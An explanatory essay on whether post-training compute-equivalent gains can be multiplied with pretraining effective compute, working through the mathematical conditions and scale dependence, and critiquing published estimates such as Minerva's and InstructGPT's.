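# Whether post-training multipliers can be added to pretraining effective compute

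## What is being added: effective compute and compute-equivalent gain

Effective compute measures progress in artificial intelligence. A new model may outperform an old one because its developers used more computation to train it or because they used a more efficient method. Effective compute combines both into one number, the amount of computation the old method would have needed to match the new model's performance. Forecasters plot this number over time and extrapolate the trend. But much recent progress has come from work that developers do on a model after its main training run. Researchers often express these later gains in the same unit, as if each came from a bigger training run. Whether they can be added to the same total depends on how researchers measured them.

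### Pretraining, post-training and inference

Developers build a large language model in stages. In pretraining, by far the best known, they feed a neural network an enormous quantity of text and adjust its internal weights so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most other techniques are ways of "harnessing" the intelligence that this one process produces. The usual score for it is pretraining loss, the model's average error in predicting text it has not seen. Lower is better. (Log-perplexity, a term that also turns up in this literature, is the same quantity.)

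Pretraining produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but not much use as an assistant. Post-training makes it useful. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, names three main methods: fine-tuning on example answers, fine-tuning on people's preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks, such as mathematics problems, where a program can check the result. Inference means running the finished model, and every use takes some computation. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, explains that developers can deliberately use more computation during inference to improve performance, chiefly by having the model write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

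The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines training compute as the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Charts of AI progress nearly always put it on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step to the right multiplies compute by the same factor. This is partly because compute varies so widely between models. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that GPT-2 took about 1.9 × 10²¹ operations to train and GPT-4 about 2.1 × 10²⁵, roughly ten thousand times as many.

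The better reason for using a logarithm is that returns to compute are proportional. Over a wide range, the loss of language models roughly follows a power law in compute. With an exponent of 0.05, for example, every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about 11 per cent, whether from 10²¹ to 10²² operations or from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵. The second increase takes a thousand times as many extra operations as the first but gives the same proportional improvement. Improvement therefore depends on the factor by which compute grows, and equal factors are equal distances on a logarithmic scale.

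### Effective compute

Suppose a new training method achieves with *C* operations what the old method achieves only with *A* times as many. Effective compute, *E*, is then

*E* = *A* × *C*, so that log *E* = log *A* + log *C*.

The second form explains why people talk about "adding" gains that they are really multiplying. The usual unit is the order of magnitude (OOM), a factor of ten, so 100× is 2 OOMs and 3× is about 0.48, the base-10 logarithm of 3. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that compute in the largest training runs grows 4.5× a year and that better training algorithms contribute another 3× a year. In OOMs that is 0.65 + 0.48 = 1.13, or a factor of 13.5, which the paper gives as "over 10x per year".

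Nobody observes *A* directly. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 base models, all scored on the same body of code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR, fits two straight lines to those losses. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Larger training runs, better algorithms or better data could each steepen the line. To separate *A* from *C*, an analyst needs the old method's scaling curve, which shows the performance of models that differ only in training compute. The analyst then reads off how much compute the old method would have needed to match the new one.

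The idea of adding the two trends goes back to Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They argued that benchmark scores are a poor measure of progress because a rise in accuracy from 94.99 to 99.99 per cent is much more impressive than one from 89 to 94 per cent, though both are about five points. Instead, they measured how many operations it took to train a network to a fixed level of performance. Their target was the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 network whose top five guesses included the right label for 79.1 per cent of images on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs. For each later design, they multiplied the operations per image by the number of images in a pass through the data and the number of passes needed to match AlexNet. By 2019 the best design needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet had, which meant that efficiency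 had doubled every 16 months.

They then combined this with an earlier OpenAI estimate that compute in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Efficiency had improved 25× by 2018, so effective compute rose 7.5 million-fold (300,000 × 25), or 5.5 + 1.4 = 6.9 OOMs. This figure is an estimate of how much more compute it would have taken to match the models of 2018 by scaling up those of 2012, with more parameters, more data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that".

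Hernandez and Brown called this part of their paper more speculative than the rest. The 25 comes from small image classifiers that used no more compute than AlexNet, while the 300,000 describes the largest runs, among which they counted the game-playing system AlphaZero. Multiplying the two assumes that an efficiency gain measured on small image classifiers also applies to much larger systems, including ones that play board games. They thought 25 was more likely too low than too high, partly because machine translation had improved 61-fold in three years, and partly because their method does not count the first appearance of an ability as a gain. They also warned that efficiency gains from different sources may combine unpredictably. For example, the inventors of batch normalisation, a technique for stabilising training, had reported that it gave a 14-fold saving on one task, but Hernandez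 and Brown could not tell how much that saving contributed to the 44×.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, extended this way of counting to what happens after pretraining. They use "post-training enhancement" for any technique that improves a model after its initial training, and they sort such techniques into five types:

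- tools, such as a calculator or a web browser that the model learns to operate
- prompting, such as putting solved examples in front of the question
- scaffolding, meaning programs that organise a model's work or pass information between several copies of it
- solution choice, where the model produces many answers and some procedure picks one
- data, meaning more or cleaner material for fine-tuning

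This is broader than post-training as Lambert describes it, because a better prompt or a new scaffold doesn't change the model's weights.

The difficulty was to compare gains on different tests. Ten points on a mathematics benchmark and ten points on a quiz of general knowledge may represent very different amounts of progress. Davidson and colleagues converted both into training compute, through a quantity they named the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). The calculation has four steps:

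1. Measure the performance *p* of a model with training compute *C* and no enhancement.
2. Measure the performance *p*\* of a model with the same training compute *C* and the enhancement.
3. Estimate *C*′, the training compute at which a model without the enhancement would reach *p*\*.
4. Divide. The CEG is *C*′/*C*.

Compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is measured against the unenhanced model. In the paper's toy example, the CEG is 5. To illustrate with invented scores, suppose a model trained with 10²⁴ operations scores 40 per cent on a test, and 55 per cent once its developers add the enhancement. If unenhanced models reach 55 per cent only at 5 × 10²⁴ operations, the enhancement is worth a fivefold increase in training compute, or 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOMs).

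Only the second step involves the enhancement. The experimenter measures a gain in score, from 40 to 55 per cent, and uses the baseline's scaling curve to convert it into a gain in compute, from 10²⁴ to 5 × 10²⁴. The result depends heavily on the slope of that curve. An enhancement that adds 4 points is worth 1.6× on a test where ten times the compute adds 20 points, but 100× on a test where ten times the compute adds only 2. Davidson and colleagues caution that a high CEG may reflect a test on which extra compute helps little, and that the CEG is meaningless when no unenhanced model of any size could do the task. They also specify that the baseline models should be compute-optimal, so that *C* is the least compute that achieves *p*. If the larger baseline models were trained on too little data for their size, the curve is flatter than it should be and the CEG comes out too high.

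CEG does not include inference compute. A technique that generates a hundred answers and submits the best one may have a large CEG while requiring a hundred times as much inference compute for each use of the model. Davidson and colleagues record that increase separately.

### Test, baseline and model size

A multiplier for pretraining has much the same form. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) uses made-up figures to sketch how an AI company probably calculates one. The company trains its 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The scaling curve for its 2025 methods shows that they would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match its performance. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an efficiency gain of about 3×. The baseline is last year's training method, whereas for a prompting technique it is the same model without the prompt.

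Both calculations produce a number without units, so their results are easy to multiply. In his 2024 forecast, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner listed effective compute alongside gains from "unhobbling", his word for unlocking abilities that a base model already has. MacAskill and Moorhouse go further and multiply their figure for yearly growth in effective compute by 3 to account for post-training, which gives "more than 30x per year". The 3× is an informal estimate from the AI company Anthropic.

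Each of these numbers depends on the test used to measure it. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, report that six years of better data were worth 12.0× and six years of better model designs 3.7×, measured on ten fairly easy benchmarks at a training budget of 10¹⁹ operations. Post-training gains can vary a great deal between tests. In the 2023 survey, the same set of tools was worth more than 20× on arithmetic and nothing on translation. Benchmark scores can also improve when pretraining loss does not. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared reasoning models whose weights are public and whose base models predict text equally well. Over time, their scores on a broad index of capabilities still rose 52 per cent as fast as those of the best open models, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 75. A multiplier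 based on pretraining loss would capture none of that improvement.

The choice of baseline can also change the measured gain, even when everyone agrees on the test. Hernandez and Brown noticed that AlexNet had reached 78.8 per cent accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and that the other 28 added only 0.3 points. If its makers had stopped at 62, the 44× gain would have been 30×.

The gain also depends on the scale at which it is measured. In Davidson's made-up case, the company could instead run its 2026 methods at the 2025 budget of 10²⁵ operations. If the old methods need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match the result, the gain is 2.5×, whereas the first calculation gave more than 3× for the same two sets of methods. He also imagines a much wider gap, with a design that reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. *On the Origin of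 Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) therefore treats the gain as a function of training compute, called the CEG function, and any quoted multiplier is one value of that function. The gain from post-training enhancements can also vary with scale. Davidson and colleagues observed that prompting a model to reason step by step usually helps large models more than small ones.

A 3× gain in pretraining and a 5× gain in post-training multiply to 15, but they amount to a 15× gain in effective compute only if a model built by the old method, without the post-training enhancement and with 15 times the training compute, would match the new system on the same test.

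## When multipliers can be added: the mathematical conditions

Whether 3× and 5× make 15× depends on two curves. One shows how well unenhanced models score at each level of training compute, and the other shows how well the same models score with the enhancement. Let *P*₀(*C*) be the unenhanced score at *C* operations and *P*₁(*C*) the enhanced score. The compute-equivalent gain at *C* is the number *m*(*C*) that solves

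*P*₀(*m*(*C*) × *C*) = *P*₁(*C*).

This line combines the four steps that Davidson and colleagues set out, with the gain written as a CEG function. On a chart with a logarithmic compute axis, log *m*(*C*) is the horizontal distance between the two curves at the height of the enhanced score.

Adding OOMs means adding several of these distances. The total is right if each multiplier stays constant as compute grows, and if researchers use the same measure of performance for every gain and measure each gain with the earlier ones already in place.

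### One measure of performance

A measure of performance includes the conditions of the test as well as its questions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) points out that scores often depend heavily on the prompt, the scaffold and the amount of inference compute. If one team lets a model answer each question once and another keeps the best of a hundred answers, their gains are on different scales even when the questions are identical.

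Researchers often measure pretraining gains as a fall in loss, whereas they measure post-training gains on benchmarks. The two can still share a scale under two assumptions. The first is that a base model's benchmark score depends only on its loss. If a new training algorithm reaches with *C* operations the loss that the old one reaches with *a* × *C*, the two resulting models then get equal scores, so the algorithm is worth the same factor *a* on the benchmark. The second is that base models with equal loss benefit equally from the post-training enhancement. The enhanced new model then performs like an enhanced old model trained with *a* × *C* operations, and the total gain is *a* × *m*(*aC*).

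Either assumption can fail. For example, a training mixture with more mathematics and less fiction might give a better starting point for reinforcement learning on mathematical problems but leave the average loss unchanged, so a measure based on loss would show no gain.

### A multiplier that does not change with compute

If *m* is the same at every scale, the enhanced curve is simply the unenhanced curve shifted to the left by log *m*. The curves can have any shape as long as they have the same one. Ho and colleagues use a straight line, in which capability is *k* × log *C* + *b*. An enhancement that changes only *b*, to *b*′, gives

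log *m* = (*b*′ − *b*) / *k*,

and *C* does not appear. If the enhancement also changes the slope, to *k*′, then

log *m*(*C*) = ((*k*′ − *k*) × log *C* + *b*′ − *b*) / *k*,

so the multiplier grows with compute when the new slope is steeper and shrinks when it is shallower. Ho and colleagues assume that algorithmic progress changes only *b*, because they do not have enough data to test the alternative. For a loss that follows a power law, the exponent plays the part of the slope. If a new method raises the exponent from 0.05 to 0.055, its multiplier grows by 0.1 OOM for every OOM of compute.

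*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* derives a CEG function for a real change in how developers divide a training budget between a larger network and more text. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase into the network. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that the two should grow about equally, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling. Taking the later rule as correct, the paper calculates the factor by which switching to it reduces the compute a developer needs. The factor is 2.6× at 10¹⁶ operations, almost exactly 1× at 10¹⁹, 3.4× at 10²² and 18× at 10²⁴, so a researcher who tested the switch only at 10¹⁹ operations would have found almost no benefit.

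*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (Forethought, 2026) points out that if researchers knew in advance that a multiplier was constant, they could find it with a single experiment at any size. Otherwise they have to experiment at many sizes.

### Scaling up an enhanced model

Suppose researchers measure *m*(*C*) and the developer then trains a model with *g* times as much compute. With the enhancement, this model matches an unenhanced one trained with *m*(*gC*) × *gC* operations. Relative to the original *C*, the total gain is

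*g* × *m*(*gC*), not *g* × *m*(*C*).

Simple addition uses the multiplier of the old model, when the one that matters is the multiplier of the new model.

An invented example shows how large the error can be. Let *x* be the base-10 logarithm of training compute, and let unenhanced models score 10(*x* − 20), so each OOM of compute adds ten points. At *x* = 23, an unenhanced model scores 30. A steep enhancement changes the score to 12(*x* − 20), and a shallow one to 8(*x* − 20) + 12. Both give 36 points at *x* = 23. Unenhanced models reach 36 at *x* = 23.6, so each enhancement is equivalent to 0.6 OOM of compute, or 4.0×, and no experiment at that size could distinguish them. A developer then multiplies training compute by 100, which raises *x* to 25.

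| Enhancement | Score at *x* = 23 | Gain at *x* = 23 (OOMs) | Score at *x* = 25 | Gain at *x* = 25 (OOMs) | Total by addition | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep: 12(*x* − 20) | 36 | 0.6 | 60 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Shallow: 8(*x* − 20) + 12 | 36 | 0.6 | 52 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 2.2 |

Addition predicts a gain of about 400× in both cases, but the true gain is 1,000× for the steep enhancement and about 160× for the shallow one. The steep multiplier rises by 0.2 OOM for every OOM of compute, and the shallow one falls at the same rate. The shallow enhancement has no effect at *x* = 26 and lowers the score beyond that. This can happen in practice. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which found that removing low-quality text from training data helps at small scales but that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all.

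Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give an extreme case. The conventional model sets capability equal to *A* × *T*, where *A* is the efficiency of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. They replace it with min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, in which better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to exploit them. If *A* and *T* are both 100, capability is 10,000. Raising *A* alone tenfold then changes nothing, and raising *T* alone tenfold multiplies capability by 10. Raising both tenfold multiplies capability by 100, whereas multiplying the two separate gains would predict an increase of only 10 times.

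Cunningham and colleagues add that past algorithms may have favoured large scale because researchers were looking for algorithms that work well at large scale. Companies that kept increasing their compute had little reason to search for methods that suit small training runs. If so, how multipliers grew with compute in the past may be a poor guide to a period when compute stops growing.

### Extra compute needed and compute saved

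So far the gain has meant the extra compute an unenhanced model would need to match an enhanced one. It can also mean the compute an enhancement saves, which is how much less an enhanced model needs to match an unenhanced one. Davidson and colleagues consider this definition equally valid, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* uses it for its CEG functions, including the Chinchilla figures above.

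The two definitions give different answers for the steep enhancement. At *x* = 23 it scores 36, which unenhanced models reach at *x* = 23.6, so the extra compute needed is 0.6 OOM, or 4.0×. Unenhanced models score 30 at *x* = 23, which the steep enhancement reaches at *x* = 22.5, so the compute saved is 0.5 OOM, or 3.2×. For the shallow enhancement, the extra compute needed is also 4.0×, but the compute saved is larger, at 5.6×. The two enhancements therefore have the same multiplier when measured by extra compute needed, but their multipliers differ by a factor of 1.8 when measured by compute saved.

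Writing *s*(*C*) for the compute saved, the relation between the two is

*s*(*C*) = *m*(*C* / *s*(*C*)).

In other words, the saving at *C* equals the extra-compute gain of the smaller, enhanced model. The two numbers agree whenever *m* is constant.

Whether to use *m* or *s* depends on the question. A forecaster who wants to know what an enhancement will add to a planned training run needs *m* at the planned size. Someone who wants to know how little compute a developer could use to reproduce today's performance needs *s*. A forecast that combines multipliers from papers that use different definitions can be wrong even if every paper is right.

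### Stacking one enhancement on another

Suppose a model has enhancement 1 and its developers then add enhancement 2. Let *m*₂(*C*) be the gain from enhancement 2 against models that already have enhancement 1. A model with both then matches a model that has only enhancement 1 but *m*₂(*C*) times as much compute. That larger model in turn matches an unenhanced model with even more compute, by a factor of *m*₁ at the larger size. The total is

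*m*₂(*C*) × *m*₁(*C* × *m*₂(*C*)).

For example, suppose enhancement 1 is the steep one and adding enhancement 2 to it is worth 0.5 OOM at every scale. At *x* = 23, simple addition gives 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 OOMs. The formula uses the steep multiplier at *x* = 23.5, which is 0.7, and gives 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2 OOMs. The second figure is correct because a model with both enhancements scores 12 × 3.5 = 42, which unenhanced models reach at *x* = 24.2.

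If *m*₁ is constant, the formula reduces to *m*₁ × *m*₂. But *m*₂ still has to be measured on models that already have enhancement 1, and published figures usually come from adding one technique to a plain baseline. Suppose the baseline score rises 10 points per OOM of compute, and two techniques each add 6 points at every scale but together add only 8, partly because they correct some of the same mistakes. Each technique alone has a constant multiplier worth 0.6 OOM. Adding the two gives 1.2 OOMs, but the techniques together are worth only 0.8.

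Davidson and colleagues suspect that techniques for the same task usually overlap in this way, because multiplying many separate gains soon gives implausibly large numbers. They had too little data to check this, but later pretraining experiments found combined gains smaller than the product of the separate gains. Techniques can also strengthen each other. A web browser is useless to a model that has not learned to use one, and the training helps little without the browser, so the two together may help far more than their separate gains suggest.

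Overlap also makes it hard to say how much each technique contributes. In the example, whichever technique is added first gets credit for 0.6 OOM and the other gets 0.2. One solution is the Shapley value, which averages each technique's contribution over every possible order. Here it gives each technique 0.4 OOM, and the shares add up to the total gain of 0.8. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* uses this method to divide progress in image classification between algorithms, compute and data. But the shares cannot be used to forecast the gain from a different combination, because each technique adds 0.6 OOM to a plain model and 0.2 to a model that already has the other, not 0.4.

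### Many tasks

Most forecasts are about general capability, but an enhancement has a separate multiplier for each task. For example, the 2023 survey includes tools that helped with arithmetic but not with translation.

A single multiplier describes an enhancement exactly only if the enhancement changes every score as more pretraining would. If we plot a model's scores as a point, with one axis for each task, adding pretraining compute moves the point along a path. An enhancement with the same multiplier on every task moves the point along that path, to where multiplying pretraining compute by that number would take it. Giving the model a calculator moves the point off the path, to a combination of strong arithmetic and ordinary translation that no amount of pretraining compute would produce. Any overall multiplier for the calculator is therefore an average across tasks, and its value depends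 on how the analyst calculates that average.

Suppose a set of tools is worth 20× (1.3 OOMs) on arithmetic and 1× on translation. Suppose also that each OOM of pretraining compute adds 5 points in arithmetic and 20 in translation. An analyst who gives the two tasks equal weight could still report any of three figures:

- 10.5×, by averaging the two multipliers
- 4.5×, by averaging the gains in OOMs
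- 1.8×, by averaging the scores and then converting the result into compute

The last method is the usual one for a composite index. The tools add 6.5 points in arithmetic and none in translation, so the average rises by 3.25 points. Since an OOM of compute raises the average by 12.5 points, the gain is 0.26 OOM. In general, if task *i* has weight *w*ᵢ, slope *k*ᵢ and multiplier *m*ᵢ, the multiplier *M* for the index is given by

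log *M* = Σ *w*ᵢ*k*ᵢ log *m*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ*k*ᵢ.

Tasks on which compute helps a lot therefore count for more, even when the official weights are equal. If arithmetic had nine-tenths of the weight, the same tools would give a multiplier of 7.9×.

The formula is exact for straight lines and approximate for curves. Ho and colleagues model each benchmark score as an S-shaped function of capability, steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. As models approach a perfect score in translation, the slope of that curve falls towards zero, and changes in the index come mostly from arithmetic. The tools' multiplier on the index then rises from 1.8× towards 20×. An index can therefore make a gain look scale-dependent even when, as here, the gain on each task is constant.

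There is also no neutral set of weights. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and that splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would roughly double its influence. They suggest that users give more weight to the benchmarks relevant to their purpose. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, such as optimising AI research benchmarks, from "broad" ones that matter across the economy for a similar reason. The same enhancement could correctly be given a large multiplier in a forecast of AI research automation and a small one in a forecast of economic growth.

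### When no unenhanced model reaches the score

The equation for *m*(*C*) has no solution if an unenhanced model of any size would fall short of the enhanced score. Davidson and colleagues give the example of agents that execute code or browse the web, which a language model cannot do on its own, however large it is.

The same thing happens when unenhanced scores level off. Suppose a model trained with 10²⁴ operations scores 40, and each additional OOM of compute halves the remaining distance to a ceiling of 60. An enhancement that raises the score to 50 is then worth 1 OOM, one that raises it to 55 is worth 2, and one that raises it to 57.5 is worth 3. Raising it to 59.9 would be worth 7.6 OOMs, and no finite amount of compute would reach 60 without the enhancement. The difference between those last two scores is well within the noise of most benchmarks.

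A fitted line can hide the problem because it produces a number even when the number is meaningless. Davidson and colleagues used models with 52 billion and 175 billion parameters to estimate the value of prompting a model to reason step by step. Without the prompt, the larger model scored worse than the smaller one on Aqua, a set of mathematical questions, so the fitted line sloped downwards. The estimated gain was 0.05, equivalent to cutting training compute by 95 per cent. The researchers called this estimate meaningless and noted that the prompt added more than ten points to the larger model's score. A line that slopes upwards too gently inflates the estimate instead. For example, a fit to one mathematics benchmark gave a gain of 1.2 million times the compute for fine-tuning combined with majority voting.

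For agents, Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing one scaffold with another. This comparison can give a meaningful number, but it changes the baseline. If a new scaffold is worth 10× relative to an old one, the 10× can go into a total that starts from the old scaffold but not one that starts from the base model, because nothing measures the gap between the base model and the old scaffold.

### The unit as an approximation

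Davidson and colleagues present the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) as a rough guide. They argue that training compute is a good proxy for general capability, since more pretraining helps with a wide variety of tasks, and that many uncertain estimates can be informative when taken together. The mathematics partly supports using CEG this way, because any smooth CEG function is nearly constant over a short enough range of compute, and the peculiarities of any one test matter less in a broad set of tasks.

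There is also evidence that one number captures much of the difference between models. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 results from 38 benchmarks to give each of 179 models a single capability score. For benchmarks with more than 40 results, this score explained an average of 81 per cent of the variation. However, they left out the many agent scaffolds built for SWE-Bench Verified, a software engineering test, partly because systems optimised for one benchmark would get unrepresentative scores. The good fit is therefore better evidence about general-purpose models than about scaffolds, which are among the enhancements forecasters want to add.

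Anyone who uses the approximation needs to limit several errors:

- **Change with scale.** If log *m* changes by at most *d* for each OOM of compute, then after *n* OOMs the sum is wrong by at most *d* × *n*. In the worked example this is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 OOM, a factor of 2.5. Keeping the error below a factor of 2 over the same range requires *d* to be no more than 0.15. At the growth rate of 4.5× a year that MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate, two OOMs of training compute take about three years.
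- **Choice of tasks.** As long as more compute never lowers a score, the multiplier for any weighted average of scores lies between the smallest and the largest multiplier for a single task. The gap between those two limits the error. For tools worth 1× on one task and 20× on another, the gap is 1.3 OOMs, which is more than three times the scaling error in the example.
- **Overlap.** The error is the difference between what an enhancement is worth alone and what it is worth on top of the others. It was 0.4 OOM for the two techniques that corrected the same mistakes. Only an experiment with both techniques can find it.
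- **Slope of the baseline.** Ho and colleagues estimated how quickly capability rises with compute in three families of Llama models, and found slopes between 0.12 and 0.20. A rise of 0.3 in their capability score converts into 12× with the lowest slope and 4.5× with the highest.

Averaging over many enhancements reduces random error, but it does not remove errors that bias the results in the same direction. Researchers have an incentive to report the benchmarks on which their technique does best, and they are more likely to include a comparison with larger models when it favors their technique. Davidson and colleagues warn that both habits inflate the published gains.

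The change with scale is currently the hardest to bound. According to Forethought, no published work gives a clear function from training compute to compute-equivalent gain for performance on whole tasks, as opposed to pretraining loss. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning and other important post-training methods are probably strongly scale-dependent, but finds no conclusive evidence. Without a measured *d*, a forecaster who adds a post-training multiplier to several years of pretraining growth cannot say how large the error might be.

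## Published benchmark results converted into compute

Most of the post-training multipliers people cite come from a December 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues. It is now dated, since it covers techniques from 2020 to 2023 and no model newer than GPT-4. Its estimates come from other researchers' papers, not new experiments. The team looked for cases in which a small model with an enhancement outscored a larger model without it. If the larger model had used 20 times as much training compute, they put the enhancement's compute-equivalent gain on that test at more than 20×.

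Most of the enhancements gave gains above 5×, and some above 20×. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training run, although some techniques made each use of the model about a hundred times as expensive. In an online summary, Davidson and colleagues put the typical gain between 5× and 30× "for relevant benchmarks". That restriction matters to anyone who wants to add the figures to a forecast of general capability.

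### Figures that depend on which models exist

The method can only give compute ratios between existing models. Google's PaLM, for example, came in three sizes, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Google trained all three on the same 780 billion tokens (words or parts of words), so their training compute differs by the same factors as their sizes. A comparison within the family can therefore give only about 8×, 9× or 67×. The survey's main figures for chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt contains worked examples with the reasoning written out, are 9× and 67×.

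The 26× figure appears twice because both comparisons used the same two sizes of GPT-3. A model with about 6 billion parameters beat the one with 175 billion when it used few-shot prompting, which puts solved examples in front of the question, and also when it used verification, in which a second model picks the best of 100 answers. Either gain could be much larger than 26×, and the two may not be close to each other.

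When several pairs of models qualified on the same test, Davidson and colleagues kept the highest ratio unless they had a specific reason to reject it. This makes sense if the gain is the same at every model size, because the highest lower bound is the most informative. But if the gain varies with size, the rule selects the size where the technique works best.

### The spread between tasks

The same enhancement often had a large effect on one test and none on another:

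| Enhancement | Largest gains | Smallest gains |
|---|---|---|
| Toolformer, a model that its developers taught to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | More than 20× on factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates | More than 7× on question answering, none on translation |
| Retrieval, which looks up similar text while the model predicts | 43× on Wikitext103 | 8× and 17× on C4, almost none on Curation Corpus and LAMBADA |
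| Few-shot prompting | More than 26× on SuperGLUE | About 2× on two question-answering tests |
| InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions | More than 130× on TruthfulQA and two summarisation tests | None on many language tests |

Toolformer did no better at translation even though a translation system was among its tools. Retrieval's 43× is also hard to generalise, because it came from text with close matches in the training corpus, as Lifland, Becker and Campos point out in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*. They wrote for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risk, and wanted one figure per technique for an "average task". They settled on 2× for retrieval and 7× for Toolformer, and describe such adjustments as guesses.

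### Minerva, and the choice of an average

Google researchers made Minerva by fine-tuning PaLM on 118 gigabytes of scientific papers, cleaned in a way that preserved the equations. The fine-tuning took about 10 per cent as much compute as pretraining. They also tried majority voting, in which the model answers a question many times and submits the most common answer. Davidson and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores of the three PaLM models on each test and used it to convert Minerva's scores into compute. The last column below is the combined gain divided by the gain from fine-tuning alone.

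| Test | Fine-tuning | In OOMs | Fine-tuning and voting | Implied gain from voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 1,700× | 3.2 | 1,200,000× | 700× |
| OCWCourses (university science) | 67× | 1.8 | 2,400× | 36× |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 5× | 0.7 | 6× | 1.2× |
| MMLU-STEM (multiple choice) | 5× | 0.7 | 12× | 2.4× |

Direct comparisons support the difference between the harder and easier tests. On MATH and OCWCourses, the smallest Minerva beat the largest PaLM, so the gain from fine-tuning was more than 67×. On the other two tests, the middle-sized Minerva scored slightly below the largest PaLM, so the gain was less than 9×. The 1,700× figure is much less certain. It relies on a hypothetical PaLM model trained with at least 25 times as much compute as the largest one Google built, and Davidson and colleagues thought some of these estimates were implausibly high.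 Another reason for doubt is that Lifland and colleagues estimated a gain from voting of only 1.4× to 2× on five other sets of results.

To add Minerva's fine-tuning to a total, a forecaster has to combine its four gains into one number. The arithmetic mean is 444×, or 2.6 OOMs, but 96 per cent of that comes from MATH. The geometric mean is 41×, or 1.6 OOMs, and suits a sum of OOMs better because it averages the OOMs. An index of scores could give an even lower figure, because tests on which compute helps a lot count for more. If ten times the compute adds four times as many points on each of the two easier tests as on each of the two harder ones, the index gives about 12×, or 1.1 OOMs.

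The MATH figure is the right one for forecasting competition mathematics, if the rest of the total also refers to MATH and the fitted line is reliable. Even 1.1 OOMs is probably too much for a forecast of general capability, because all four tests cover mathematics and science, and fine-tuning on scientific papers is unlikely to help as much with other work.

### InstructGPT's 3,900×

The largest figure in the survey's summary comes from InstructGPT. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on examples of people following instructions, then used reinforcement learning to make its answers more like those human raters preferred. By raters' preferences, the fine-tuning helped more than making the model 30 times larger, and reinforcement learning then helped more than making the fine-tuned model 130 times larger. Davidson and colleagues multiplied the two factors and reported a gain of more than 3,900×. A footnote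 to the same passage gives the product as 4 × 130, or 520, so the paper's two totals differ by a factor of 7.5.

OpenAI's models ranged from 1.3 billion to 175 billion parameters, a factor of about 130, so comparing two of them can't directly measure a gain larger than that. But the smallest model with both stages of training beat the largest model with neither, which implies a gain of more than 130×.

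Getting from there to 3,900× requires two comparisons. In the first, the smallest model after both stages beats a 175-billion-parameter model that has had only the fine-tuning. In the second, that larger model would have to beat an unenhanced model 30 times its size, with 5.25 trillion parameters, which OpenAI did not have. The 30× must therefore come from a fine-tuned model with at most about 6 billion parameters, because 30 times that is already the size of the largest GPT-3.

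The product would therefore be valid if fine-tuning were worth at least 30× at 175 billion parameters as well as at 6 billion. This condition is the stacking rule for multipliers that change with scale, and only an experiment at the larger size could check whether it holds. Both numbers are lower bounds, and their product is also a lower bound if each one holds at the size where the calculation uses it.

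In the same results, a good prompt alone improved GPT-3 by more than a 130-fold increase in size did. Including that gain would raise the product to 130 × 30 × 130, or about 500,000×, even though the models' sizes differ by a factor of 130. Size probably makes little difference on a test where several techniques each beat a 130-fold increase in it. Davidson and colleagues also call the measure overly optimistic, because the reinforcement learning directly optimised for raters' preferences. For an average task, Lifland and colleagues cut the total to 30×.

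### Weak and shifting baselines

The chain-of-thought figures depend on PaLM's largest model, which Google trained on only 1.4 tokens per parameter, while Chinchilla scaling suggests about 20. An undertrained large model is easier for a smaller one to match, so Davidson and colleagues concluded that they had overestimated the gain. GPT-3's largest model was also undertrained, at 1.7 tokens per parameter. The small models in both families were trained on more data than they needed, which biases the estimates downward, but Davidson and colleagues judged this effect too small to cancel the overestimate for PaLM.

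In an appendix, they repeated the calculation with results that Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2023, from models that were probably better trained. Excluding one meaningless result, the gains ranged from 1.2× on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, to 2× on HellaSwag, a common-sense test. Their geometric mean is about 1.5×, compared with 9× or more on several tests of PaLM.

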